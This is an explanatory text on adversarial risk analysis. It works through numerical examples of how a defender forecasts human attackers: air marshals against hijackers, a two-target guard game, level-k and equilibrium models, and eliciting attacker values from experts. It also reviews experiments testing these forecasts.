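An attacker is deciding whether to hijack a plane, and the defender draws possible values and beliefs for him from her own uncertainty about him. He values a failed attempt at 0. In one draw, he values success at 70 and staying at home at 30. He gives an attempt a 0.2 chance of success if marshals are aboard and 0.8 if they are not, and he thinks marshals are aboard with probability 0.75. His overall chance of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so an attempt is worth 24.5 to him and he stays at home. In the next draw, the probabilities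 are the same, but he values success at 90 and staying at home at 25. An attempt is now worth 31.5, so this draw counts as an attack. The forecast probability of an attack is the share of draws that count as attacks, not the attacker's 35% chance of success. His uncertainty about the outcome is already included in his expected utility, so the forecast is uncertain only because the defender is unsure of his values and beliefs.

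If the attack is a quantity, such as the amount of explosive, then for each level a she records the share of draws in which the attacker's best amount is at most a. She then uses the forecast in her own problem to calculate the expected utility of each defence. With only a few defences and attacks, she can do the sum by hand. Otherwise she can simulate again, drawing attacks from the forecast and outcomes from p_D(s | d, a) for each defence and averaging her utility over the draws.

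*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) uses the same single-stage model and identifies Π_A as the difficult input. The attacker's beliefs about the defence depend on how he thinks the defender reasons, which may depend on how he thinks she expects him to act. She has to end this chain of reasoning somewhere, and the example below stops after one such step.

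### The air marshals

Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to the marshals case. The authority's own assessments are below, and the utilities include the cost of the marshals.

| | Utility if a hijacking succeeds | Utility if none succeeds | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 |

If terrorists attempt a hijacking, the authority's expected payoff is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 with marshals and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 without them. If terrorists do not attempt one, its payoff is 80 with marshals and 100 without.

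The authority believes the threat comes from one of two kinds of group, Class I with probability 0.8 or Class II with probability 0.2. For each class, it specifies distributions over the group's utilities and success probabilities. A uniform distribution makes every value in a range equally likely. The triangular distributions used here have their most likely value at one end of the range, and the probability density falls in a straight line to the other end.

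| What the authority is unsure of | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the group of a successful hijacking | Triangular, 50 to 100, most likely 100 | Triangular, 0 to 100, most likely 100 |
| Value of not attempting one | Triangular, 0 to 50, most likely 0 | Triangular, 0 to 100, most likely 0 |
| Chance of success against marshals, as the group sees it | Uniform, 0 to 0.5 | Triangular, 0 to 0.5, most likely 0 |
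| Chance of success without marshals, as the group sees it | Uniform, 0.5 to 1 | Triangular, 0.5 to 1, most likely 1 |
| Group's probability that marshals are flying | From a model of how the group sees the authority | Beta distribution with mean 0.75 |

Both classes value a failed attempt at 0. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. The one for Class II is narrow, with about as much uncertainty as an estimate from 100 flights, 75 of which had marshals. The authority has no idea how such a group would reason about marshals, so it directly states what it expects the group to believe.

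The authority thinks a Class I group can put itself in the authority's place, so it also models how the group sees the authority's decision. It assumes the group thinks a successful hijacking is worth between 0 and 40 to the authority and the absence of one between 60 and 100, whether or not marshals fly. In the group's view, the chance that an attempt succeeds without marshals is a random number b between 0 and 1, and with marshals it is between 0 and b. The group must also guess how likely the authority thinks an attack is. The authority has no further information about this guess, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and ends the regress there.

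The simulation for Class I then has two rounds. The authority first draws 10,000 versions of itself as the group might see it, works out the better defence for each, and records how often that is marshals. Rios and Rios Insua do not print this share, but their inputs imply about two thirds. It is not higher because the group is unsure whether the authority finds marshals costly, and in many draws the imagined authority gains little from them. The share becomes the mean of a beta distribution for Π_A, with a weight of only ten observations because the authority does not fully trust its model of the group's beliefs. In the second round, the authority draws 10,000 Class I groups, each with its own utilities, success probabilities and belief about marshals, and counts how many would attack. Class II needs only the second round.

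Attacking was the attacker's best choice in 84% of the Class I draws and 39% of the Class II draws. The forecast probability of an attack is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. Given that forecast, the authority's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

### How much the advice depends on the forecast

With 10,000 draws, the simulation error in each share is no more than about half a percentage point. The inputs are a much larger source of error. The 0.75 depends on sixteen distributions and the class weights, and the authority could reasonably have chosen different ones.

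The decision is far less sensitive than the forecast. If π is the probability of an attempt, using marshals is worth 80 − 8π to the authority and not using them is worth 100 − 72π. The two are equal at π = 20/64 = 0.3125, and marshals are better above that. The forecast could therefore be less than half its computed value without changing the decision.

Changing only the nested step for Class I or only the class weights would not change the advice. With the current class weights, the forecast is lowest when every group is certain that marshals are flying, because a group that expects marshals is less inclined to attack. Even then, 60% of Class I groups and 20% of Class II groups would attack, which gives a forecast of 0.52. If every group belonged to Class II, the forecast would be 0.39, still above the break-even point of 0.3125. To bring it below that point, the authority would have to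 change both inputs, for example by deciding that the threat is mostly from Class II and that such groups are almost sure marshals are flying.

A more vulnerable assumption is that some group is considering a hijacking, which the example takes for granted because the weights 0.8 and 0.2 add up to one. If the authority thought this only 40% likely over the period in question, the forecast would fall to 0.30. Marshals would then score 77.6 and no marshals 78.4. To check the advice, the authority would do better to ask its intelligence analysts how likely it is that such a group exists than to refine its model of what the group believes.

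### What point estimates leave out

The distributions are needed because their averages give a different answer. With the Class I inputs averaged, the group values a successful hijacking at 83.3 and not attempting one at 16.7, and it puts its chance of success at 0.25 against marshals and 0.75 without them. An attempt is worth 20.8 to the group if marshals are flying and 62.5 if they are not. Both exceed 16.7, so attacking is the better choice whatever the authority does. An equilibrium computed from these point estimates therefore predicts an attack with certainty. The authority's best reply is to fly marshals, which gives it an expected utility of 72.

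The advice is the same as ARA's, but the prediction is more confident than the authority's knowledge justifies. The margin between 20.8 and 16.7 is small compared with the spread of the inputs, and in 16% of the draws staying at home is the better choice. In one such draw, the group might value success at 70 and staying at home at 25, put its chance of success at 0.1 against marshals and 0.6 without them, and think marshals 80% likely. Its overall chance of success is then 0.2, so an attempt is worth only 14.

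For Class II, the averages instead underestimate the probability of an attack. At the average inputs, an attempt has a one in three chance of success and is worth 22.2 to the attacker, while staying at home is worth 33.3. The predicted probability of an attack is therefore zero, but the simulated probability is 0.39. If Class II were the only threat, an authority using the averages would save the cost of marshals, while one using the simulated forecast would favour marshals by about 77 to 72. Rios and Rios Insua argue for using distributions because a single estimate of the attacker's utilities and probabilities can produce only a single predicted attack.

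### Three kinds of uncertainty

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts, following Merrick and Parnell's *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011). Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen. In the marshals case it is the 0.1 and 0.8 chances that an attempt succeeds, and spying on the group would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's values, beliefs and resources, and the distributions U_A, P_A and Π_A represent it. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker reaches a decision. He may maximise expected utility, look for an equilibrium, or follow some rule of thumb.

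Banks and colleagues illustrate aleatory, epistemic and concept uncertainty with two collectors, Daphne and Apollo, who make sealed bids for a rare book. If Daphne could not inspect the book, its condition is an aleatory uncertainty. Her epistemic uncertainties are how much Apollo wants the book and how much money he has. Her concept uncertainty is whether he calculates an equilibrium bid or offers some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

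The marshals example covers only two of the three. Both classes of group maximise expected utility, and the authority gives no probability to any other way of choosing. Rios and Rios Insua defend this with research suggesting that terrorists tend to direct limited resources where they can do serious damage with a good chance of success. That research supports the assumption that terrorists respond to incentives, but not that a group always finds its best option when the options differ as little in value as they often do here. A defender who doubts that the group always does so can give some weight to other models of the attacker's reasoning and average the forecasts.

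Dividing the uncertainty also lets engineers or marshals judge how often an attempt would succeed, while intelligence analysts judge what the group wants. Merrick and Parnell compared event trees, game theory and several other methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that directly judging the probabilities of an attacker's decisions is complex, particularly because he adapts to the defence, and that ARA helps to break the task into simpler judgments.

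Forecasting the attack this way requires more judgments. Joshi and colleagues count n − 1 distributions for ARA in a basic game with n players, one forecast for each opponent, against n × (n − 1) for Bayesian game theory. That comparison makes ARA look simpler than it is, because it counts each forecast as a single item. When the defender builds the forecast from the attacker's problem, the number of inputs grows, as it did for the marshals. Banks and colleagues themselves conclude that every version of the method takes considerable effort.

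### Probabilities in proportion to expected utility

Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, write their proportional rule for a group j that intends to attack. The probability that it chooses weapon i is

P(i | j) = EU_j(i) / Σ_k EU_j(k)

where EU_j(i) is the expected utility of weapon i to the group, as the defender estimates it, and the sum covers all the weapons it could choose. They then multiply by a base rate, the probability that the group attempts any attack in the period. Their method thus has a place for the question that the marshals example skips.

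In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, one group's expected utilities are 0.27 for a nuclear warhead, 5.6 for a dirty bomb, 8.3 for smallpox and 12.2 for repeated conventional attacks. The rule gives these probabilities of 0.01, 0.21, 0.31 and 0.47. The base rate for the group is 0.4, so the probability that it attempts repeated conventional attacks is about 0.19.

Rios and Rios Insua's objection applies here, since this group's best option is always the conventional campaign. Paté-Cornell and Guikema recognised the problem, writing that if the United States knew a group's utilities with certainty, it could give the group's best option a probability of one, and that their rule reflects American uncertainty about those utilities "to some degree". But the formula doesn't measure that uncertainty. A defender with an informant inside the group and one who is guessing would get the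 same four probabilities from the same four estimates. In ARA, the informant would narrow the defender's distributions, and the forecast would move towards certainty.

The rule's probabilities also change if the same constant is added to all of the attacker's utilities, even though this leaves the attacker's preferences unchanged. If all the group's outcomes were worth 10 more, the expected utilities would be 10.27, 15.6, 18.3 and 22.2. The probability of a nuclear attack would rise from 0.01 to 0.15, and that of the conventional campaign would fall to 0.33. Under ARA, the best option in each draw would stay the same, so the forecast would too.

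The forecast also depends on how the analyst lists the options. Splitting the conventional campaign into one by truck and one by car, each worth 12.2, would raise its combined probability to 0.63. ARA avoids this only if the analyst gives both versions the same drawn values, because independent draws would give the campaign two chances to come out best.

The last row of this table comes from applying the proportional rule to the average inputs for the marshals. The middle row assumes that each class takes its best option at the average inputs.

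| Method | Class I attacks | Class II attacks | Overall forecast | Advantage of marshals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARA simulation | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 28 |
| Best option at average inputs | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 31 |
| Proportional rule | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 20 |

All three forecasts are well above 0.3125. The middle row is close to ARA overall only because its errors for the two classes partly cancel. The proportional rule happens to agree with ARA for Class II, but it understates the threat from Class I, where attacking is clearly better in most draws.

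### A test with real forecasts

None of this shows that forecasts built from the attacker's problem are more accurate than a plain guess. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether they are, run in April 2019 with 96 people in Spain. Participants forecast whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tournament. For each event, they first gave a direct probability, then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the public figure would act and the figure's actual chance of success.

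These two estimates are enough for a forecast. If acting and succeeding is worth 1 and acting and failing is worth 0, the lowest acceptable chance of success, p_B, is the utility of not acting, and the actual chance, p_C, is the expected utility of acting. A strict maximiser of expected utility acts if p_C is larger than p_B. ARA treats both as uncertain and forecasts the probability of acting as Pr(P_B < P_C). Gomez and colleagues did not ask the participants how uncertain they were, and instead assumed a wider spread for those who said they knew less about the subject. They also tried the proportional rule, p_C / (p_C + p_B), and the logit rule, a standard formula in economics that makes the better option more likely to be chosen but never certain.

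Suppose a participant thought May would call an election only if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her actual chance was 40%. The probability that she calls one is then 0 under the strict rule, 0.40 under the proportional rule and 0.45 under the logit rule. ARA gives 0.16 if the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is 0.2, and would approach 0.5 for a participant who knew almost nothing.

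Gomez and colleagues scored every forecast by its squared distance from what happened. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The ARA, proportional and logit forecasts all did better on average than the direct ones. The strict rule did worse because it always forecasts 0 or 1, so it scores 1 whenever it is wrong. None of the three better rules was clearly best, so the experiment does not settle the argument with Paté-Cornell and Guikema. The experiment also fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which removes the proportional rule's sensitivity to added constants.

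Insight into the decision makers may explain less of the gain than it appears to. With these inputs the logit rule always gives a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, so it protects poor forecasters from large errors even when their estimates are bad. Gomez and colleagues found that all the rules tended to help the worst forecasters and hurt the best, and that this effect was strongest for the logit rule and weakest for ARA. About half of the forecasts still scored worse than 0.25 under every rule. The scores for all 288 sets of answers depended on the outcomes of only three events, and none of the three decision makers was an enemy trying to mislead the forecasters.

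The experiment does give some support for asking for the parts separately. About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the participant's own two estimates, for example by calling an action unlikely while putting its chance of success above the acceptable minimum. Most participants did not change their direct forecast when asked again, but those who did improved it by 0.05 on average. Gomez and colleagues also averaged the rebuilt forecasts of the 36% of participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions, and this average scored 0.194.

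## Choosing a model of how the attacker reasons

The air marshals example stopped the chain of "he thinks that she thinks" after one step. Analysts can also handle the chain in other ways, which rest on different assumptions about how the attacker thinks and can lead to different defences.

### The regress and where to stop it

Rios and Rios Insua write the chain as a loop. Round i of the loop has four lines:

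A^i = the attack a that maximises Σ_d Π_A^i(d) · [Σ_s U_A^i(a, s) · P_A^i(s | d, a)]

Π_D^(i−1)(a) = Pr(A^i = a)

D^i = the defence d that maximises Σ_a Π_D^i(a) · [Σ_s U_D^i(d, s) · P_D^i(s | d, a)]

Π_A^i(d) = Pr(D^i = d)

A quantity's superscript is its depth in the chain. In round 1, A^1 is the attack the attacker would choose and Π_D^0 is the defender's actual forecast, π_D. She can usually judge his utilities U_A^1 and outcome probabilities P_A^1 herself. To get his belief about the defence, Π_A^1, she solves her own problem as he would see it, using the utilities U_D^1 and probabilities P_D^1 that he attributes to her. This requires Π_D^1, the forecast he thinks she has made, which she gets from the first two lines of round 2.

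She continues as long as she knows enough to fill in the utilities and probabilities of the next problem. When she doesn't, she states the missing probabilities directly. If she has no basis for them, she uses a non-informative distribution, as the authority did for Class I. This distribution favours no value over another. Banks and colleagues find this approach more natural than fixing the number of steps in advance.

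The last distribution represents ignorance, so the advice should not depend on it. Rios and Rios Insua conclude that if a different distribution would change the recommended defence, the defender should gather more intelligence first. The advice about the marshals would not change, because the forecast stays above the break-even point whatever a Class I group believes about them.

The game with one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 1, fails it. Suppose both sides know these values and the defender is unsure only about beliefs. She should guard target 1, which is worth 3, if she thinks the probability that the attacker will strike it is above 0.25. The attacker should strike target 1 if he thinks the probability that it is guarded is below 0.75.

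If the defender stops at the first step, she treats every value of the attacker's belief that she will guard target 1 as equally likely. His belief is below 0.75 in 75% of draws, so her forecast of a strike on target 1 is 0.75. If she goes a step further, she instead treats every value of the forecast he attributes to her as equally likely. That forecast is above 0.25 in 75% of draws, and the defender he imagines then guards target 1. His belief therefore centres on 0.75, where he is indifferent between the targets. With a beta distribution around that value as loose as the one for Class I in the marshals case, his belief is below 0.75 in 45% of draws, so her forecast is 0.45. After one more step, the forecast he attributes to her centres on 0.75. Nearly every draw is above 0.25, so he expects her to guard target 1 and strikes target 2.

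| Where she assumes ignorance | Her forecast of a strike on target 1 | Best place for the guard |
|---|---|---|
| His belief about the guard | 0.75 | Target 1 |
| The forecast he attributes to her | 0.45 | Target 1 |
| The belief he thinks she attributes to him | Almost 0 | Target 2 |

The guard moves from row to row even though the defender has learned nothing new about the attacker. Under Rios and Rios Insua's rule, she should not act on any of the three forecasts until she knows more about him. Meanwhile, the equilibrium plan, which covers target 1 with probability 0.75, limits her expected loss to 0.75 whatever he does. Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who saw the regress as a reason to solve both sides' problems together.

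### Attackers who do not think about the defender

The simplest way to avoid the regress is to assume that the attacker pays no attention to what the defender might do. She can then forecast him from his record. Banks and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of combining an initial opinion with counts:

π_D(a) = (α_a + x_a) / Σ_b (α_b + x_b)

Here x_a is the number of past attacks of type a, and α_a acts like a count of imaginary past attacks that represents her opinion before she looks at the record. Suppose she has seen six attacks of one type, three of another and none of a third. With α = 1 for each type, the forecast probabilities are 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. With α = 10, they are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. When attacks are rare, as in terrorism, the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

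Game theorists call a two-sided version of this method fictitious play. If each side keeps responding to the other's record, play converges on a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. A defender has no such guarantee if only she uses the method and she sees only a few attacks. Her counts were also recorded under the defences in place at the time, so they can mislead her when she changes those defences, as in Brown and Cox's example of the elite teams. The method suits opponents she meets often and whose habits change slowly, such as fare dodgers.

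Wang puts Paté-Cornell and Guikema's proportional rule in the same class because the rule gives the attacker preferences among his weapons but no expectation about what the defender will do.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models assume the attacker reasons to a fixed depth. A level-0 player does not reason about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes the resulting advice as trying to think one level deeper than the opponent.

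In the two-target game, suppose a level-0 player picks a target at random. The higher levels then choose as follows.

| Level | Attacker strikes | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target 1 | Target 1 |
| 2 | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| 3 | Target 2 | Target 2 |
| 4 | Target 1 | Target 2 |
| 5 | Target 1 | Target 1 |

Level 5 repeats level 1, so deeper reasoning never settles on an answer, and the advice is good only if the defender gets the attacker's level right. If she mistakes a level-1 attacker for a level-2 one, she guards target 2, he strikes target 1, and she loses 3. If she mistakes a level-2 attacker for a level-1 one, she guards target 1, he strikes target 2, and she loses 1. The advice also depends on how level 0 is defined. If a level-0 defender always guards the more valuable target, a level-1 attacker strikes target 2 instead of target 1.

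Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) weakens the cycle by adding uncertainty about the attacker's values and beliefs, so the forecast gives each target some probability. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines a level-k model with robust optimisation, which looks for choices that still work well when the inputs are wrong.

### How many levels people use

In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) had people play two-player games with three options per player. They compared people's choices with those of five types of player, who differed in their beliefs about the other players and in how well they found the best reply. They also tested for a sixth type, who correctly anticipates how everyone else will play, but rejected it based on the results. Banks and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Stahl and Wilson, report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly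 structured games such as chess.

Other laboratory games give similar depths of reasoning. In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, which *Level-k thinking* explains, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8, while the equilibrium is 0. Nagel's players clustered at 33.3 and 22.2, which matches levels 1 and 2 but does not prove that they reasoned in those steps.

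In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 19 is level 1, asking for 18 is level 2, and so on. In equilibrium, most requests are between 15 and 17, or levels 3 to 5. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), the game's designers found that a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers best explained what people did. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* concludes that level-k models often predict people's choices better than equilibrium does when they play a game for the first time.

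The closest laboratory game to a defender guarding targets is hide-and-seek. Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues had one player hide a prize in one of four boxes, labelled A, B, A and A, and another player guess which box held it. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time. In the experiments, both favoured the middle A, seekers even more strongly than hiders, so seekers won more often than the equilibrium predicts. A defender who knew her attacker's habits this well could gain by departing from her equilibrium plan.

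If people's levels of reasoning were stable across games, an analyst could measure an attacker's level in one setting and use it in another. The evidence gives little support for this stability. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested it across games, and later papers cite their results as evidence that it is limited. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) had the same people play the guessing game and the 11–20 game, and the levels implied by their choices in the two games had a correlation of −0.02. The messages they sent to persuade a teammate did show some stability, so part of the problem may be that choices are a poor guide to reasoning. But an analyst is more likely to have an attacker's past choices than his planning messages.

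Levels also vary between people. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied the indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They asked players for their whole strategies and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of players as level 1 or 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels. A terrorist cell or a ransomware gang may therefore reason beyond level 2, because an organised group can spend months planning and learn from its failures, while volunteers in experiments decide alone, in minutes, for small sums.

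### Attackers who look for an equilibrium

A defender may instead believe that the attacker has studied game theory, or that his habits have settled into the behaviour it predicts. She then samples his utilities and outcome probabilities from her distributions, along with the ones he attributes to her. For each sample she solves the game as he sees it, and she averages his equilibrium strategies to get the forecast. She then chooses her own best defence against that forecast, rather than using an equilibrium strategy.

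This last step matters when he has misjudged her. In the two-target game, if he wrongly thinks she would lose 3 at either target, he strikes each half the time. She knows she would lose only 1 at target 2, so she keeps the guard at target 1 and loses 0.5 on average, compared with 0.75 in the true equilibrium.

The mirror equilibrium goes further by assuming that the attacker analyses the defender in the way she analyses him. Wang applies it to a convoy commander who must choose a route while insurgents choose where to plant bombs. Both sides decide before the convoy leaves. The commander's forecast of the attack must be the average of the insurgents' best attacks over everything she thinks they might value, given what they expect her to do. What they expect must in turn be her best response to that same forecast, given the payoffs they attribute to her. Wang proves that at least one such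 forecast exists when the commander considers a finite number of possibilities.

Wang's smallest example has two routes and three possibilities for what the attacker values and what he thinks she values.

| Probability of this case | Chance he gives the convoy of taking route 1 | Probability that he attacks route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast is 1/2 × 0.27 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.3. It is consistent because, at 0.3, the payoffs he attributes to her in the first two cases make the routes equally good for her. This allows the 0.4. In the third case, the payoffs make route 1 slightly better, so he expects her there.

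Wang shows that the mirror forecast equals the Nash equilibrium when nobody is uncertain about anything, and that otherwise the two generally differ. In this example they barely differ. Nash equilibrium with averaged payoffs gives a probability of 0.302 for an attack on route 1, and Bayes-Nash equilibrium gives 0.295 or 0.308 depending on the attacker's type. If the commander's payoffs are the ones he attributes to her in the first two cases, the mirror forecast also leaves her indifferent between the routes.

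Wang argues that the method needs no common knowledge, because every probability in it is the defender's own. But the method assumes that the attacker expects her to respond to exactly the forecast she makes. He could work out that forecast only if he knew her probabilities for the three cases, which she has reason to hide. A defender who rejects common knowledge as unrealistic should be wary of this assumption too.

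### Mixing the models

A defender who is unsure which of these models fits can use a weighted average of their forecasts. Banks and colleagues suggest, for example, a probability of 1/3 each that the opponent seeks a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, is level 0 or is level 1. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) shows how to revise the weights as she observes the opponent's actions, so that models that predict those actions well gain weight.

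In the two-target game, the equilibrium-seeker strikes target 1 with probability 0.25, the level-0 attacker with probability 0.5, and the level-1 attacker with certainty. If the defender gives the three models equal weight, she forecasts a strike on target 1 with probability 0.58 and guards it. If the attacker then strikes target 2, that rules out the level-1 model. The weights become 0.6 for the equilibrium-seeker and 0.4 for level 0, and the forecast for target 1 falls to 0.35.

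Further strikes on target 2 push the forecast towards 0.25 but never below it, because none of her models gives target 2 more than a three-quarters chance of being struck. She would keep the guard at target 1 and lose 1 at every attack. If she had given 5% probability to a level-2 attacker, who always strikes target 2, the forecast would fall to 0.24 after three such strikes and she would move the guard. So even unlikely models deserve some weight if they would call for a different defence. However, an attacker who learns her rule can exploit it by striking target 2 three times to draw the guard away from target 1.

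### What each model requires

Banks and colleagues compare the models by cognitive load, meaning the quantities the defender has to assess. Under every model, she has to assess her own utilities and outcome probabilities. The table lists what else each model requires.

| Model of the attacker | Further quantities |
|---|---|
| Non-strategic | Her forecast itself, from records or experts |
| Maximises expected utility, with beliefs she states directly | His utilities, his outcome probabilities, his beliefs about her defence |
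| Maximises expected utility after analysing her decision | His utilities and outcome probabilities; the utilities, outcome probabilities and forecast he attributes to her |
| Seeks an equilibrium | His utilities and outcome probabilities; the utilities and outcome probabilities he attributes to her |
| Mirror equilibrium | The same four as the equilibrium-seeker; the consistency condition supplies the beliefs |
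| Mixture | Everything its component models need, and a weight for each |

Each further step in the regress replaces one belief with three new quantities. The marshals example used direct beliefs for Class II and one more step for Class I. The equilibrium models shift the effort from assessing these quantities to computation, because the defender has to solve a game instead of one side's decision problem.

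The counts also don't show how hard the items are to judge. An engineer may know what a group could achieve with a given weapon, but hardly anyone knows what the group thinks the government thinks of it. This is a reason to model only a few steps of the attacker's reasoning, unless a further step would change the defence.

### Eliciting the attacker's values from experts

Every model except the non-strategic one requires the attacker's utilities, which analysts cannot get by asking him. Ralph Keeney proposed in 2007 that they instead interview people who know the attacking group and build its utility function from their answers. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, describes how to turn such interviews into probability distributions.

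The analyst lists the attacking group's objectives, such as casualties, publicity and money, and scores each outcome on each objective. A weighted sum of the scores gives V, the value of the outcome to the group. Experts estimate the weights, and the analyst represents uncertainty about them with a Dirichlet distribution around the estimates. The analyst then chooses a curve that converts V into utility, such as 1 − exp(−λV) for a group that avoids risk or exp(λV) for one that seeks it, and gives λ a range of values.

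Experts may find it easier to rank attacks by their appeal to the group than to judge how much weight the group gives each of its objectives. A method that Chen Wang and Vicki Bier published in 2013 needs only the rankings. It searches for a distribution over the weights that reproduces the spread of the experts' rankings and stays as close as possible to a neutral starting point. It also includes an extra, unobserved objective to allow for motives that the analysts have missed.

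For the attacker's outcome probabilities, the defender can start from her own if she thinks he has similar information, and put a beta distribution around them. With mean m and variance v, the two parameters of the distribution are

α = m · [m(1 − m) − v] / v and β = (1 − m) · [m(1 − m) − v] / v

If the defender thinks the attacker puts his chance of success at about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then v = 0.01, α = 6 and β = 14. If he then succeeds in four of five attempts, she adds four to α and one to β, which raises the mean to 10/25 = 0.4.

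Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues also argue that a forecast built from such parts is more precise than one judged directly. In their simulated comparison, the directly judged probabilities could take any values consistent with the defence reducing the chance of attack, and they had a variance of 0.056. The forecasts built from the attacker's problem had a variance of 0.000022, but this measures only simulation error. A forecast of 2/3 from 10,000 draws has a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or 0.000022, and a million draws would make it a hundred times smaller without adding any information about the attacker. The comparison therefore does not support the claim, and the case for building forecasts from parts has to depend on testing them against actual events.

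### Testing the forecasts

A direct test would compare forecasts written in advance with what attackers did. Major terrorist attacks are too rare for such a test, and agencies rarely publish their assessments. Researchers have instead used other conflicts, public figures, volunteers and simulations.

Green (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about decisions in eight real conflicts. Using unaided judgment, the experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Green also asked some novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say in how many each decision would occur, which might have made them think about base rates. Their 89 forecasts were no more accurate than 96 from novices who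 picked the most likely decision.

Green concluded that nobody should use expert judgment to predict decisions in conflicts. This is evidence against asking specialists directly for π_D(a), as analysts did for the branches of the 2006 bioterrorism event tree. It is weaker evidence against ARA, in which specialists assess the attacker's values and beliefs and the prediction is calculated from those assessments. But if specialists misjudge what an opponent will do because they misunderstand what he wants, ARA's forecast will contain the same mistake.

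The experiment by Gomez and colleagues comes closest to testing that division of labour. In it, rebuilt forecasts were more accurate than direct ones on average. The participants were a cross-section of adults, about half of them with higher education, and were paid according to their accuracy. Those who said they knew more about a subject forecast it better. This is in tension with Green's finding that experience did not help, although the two studies measured knowledge differently.

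After thinking through the parts, participants rarely corrected a direct forecast that contradicted their own estimates. Only 13% of these forecasts became consistent on the second attempt. An analyst who asks experts for the parts should therefore combine their estimates herself. Gomez and colleagues did not compare their method with role-playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict. They cite earlier work by Green in which role-playing predicted decisions better than game theory or unaided judgment, so it is the obvious method to compare with ARA.

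The logit rule is a form of quantal response, the most common model of an opponent who makes mistakes. The attacker chooses attack a with probability proportional to exp(λ · EU(a)), where EU(a) is his expected utility from that attack. At λ = 0 he chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best attack. Unlike the attacker in the marshals example, he would be unpredictable even to someone who knew his values and beliefs exactly. A defender can include such mistakes in ARA by drawing λ from a probability distribution, along with the attacker's values.

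Allowing for the attacker's mistakes changes the best defence. With the guard at target 1 three quarters of the time, both targets are worth 0.75 to the attacker, so a quantal responder strikes each half the time. He strikes target 1 more often than the equilibrium attacker does, which makes extra protection there worthwhile. If λ = 1, the defender's best plan covers target 1 with probability 0.88. He then strikes it 37% of the time, and her expected loss falls from 0.75 to 0.69. If he makes no mistakes, he always strikes target 2 and she loses 0.88. That increase of 0.13 is about twice the 0.06 she saves when she is right about his mistakes.

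Whether the gamble succeeds depends on how people behave. The trials by Tambe's group favoured plans that allowed for imperfect rationality, but their subjects were fare dodgers and volunteers, who make many small, quick decisions, so their behaviour is a poor guide to λ for a group that plans one large attack.

Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) study how much a player gains by modelling her opponent in *Adversarial Graph Traversal*. A simulated traveller crosses a grid of 36 junctions, pays to use each road and collects a reward the first time she reaches a junction. At each turn, an opponent cuts the reward at one junction next to her by 30%. A level-0 opponent cuts the best reward, while a level-1 opponent expects her to avoid the best one and cuts the second best. She starts out thinking the two kinds of opponent equally likely and updates her belief whenever a reward is suspiciously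 low.

The simulation used 100 random grids. On each grid it ran every combination of three search methods, three degrees of optimism about rewards, three situations (no opponent, a level 0 opponent and a level 1 opponent) and two kinds of traveller, one who allows for an opponent and one who does not, for a total of 5,400 runs. The traveller earned about 70 points without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent when there was none lowered earnings by nearly 5 points. The paper describes the gain from allowing for a real opponent as comparable, but its analysis of variance, which splits the variation in earnings between the factors, implies an average gain closer to 3.4 points.

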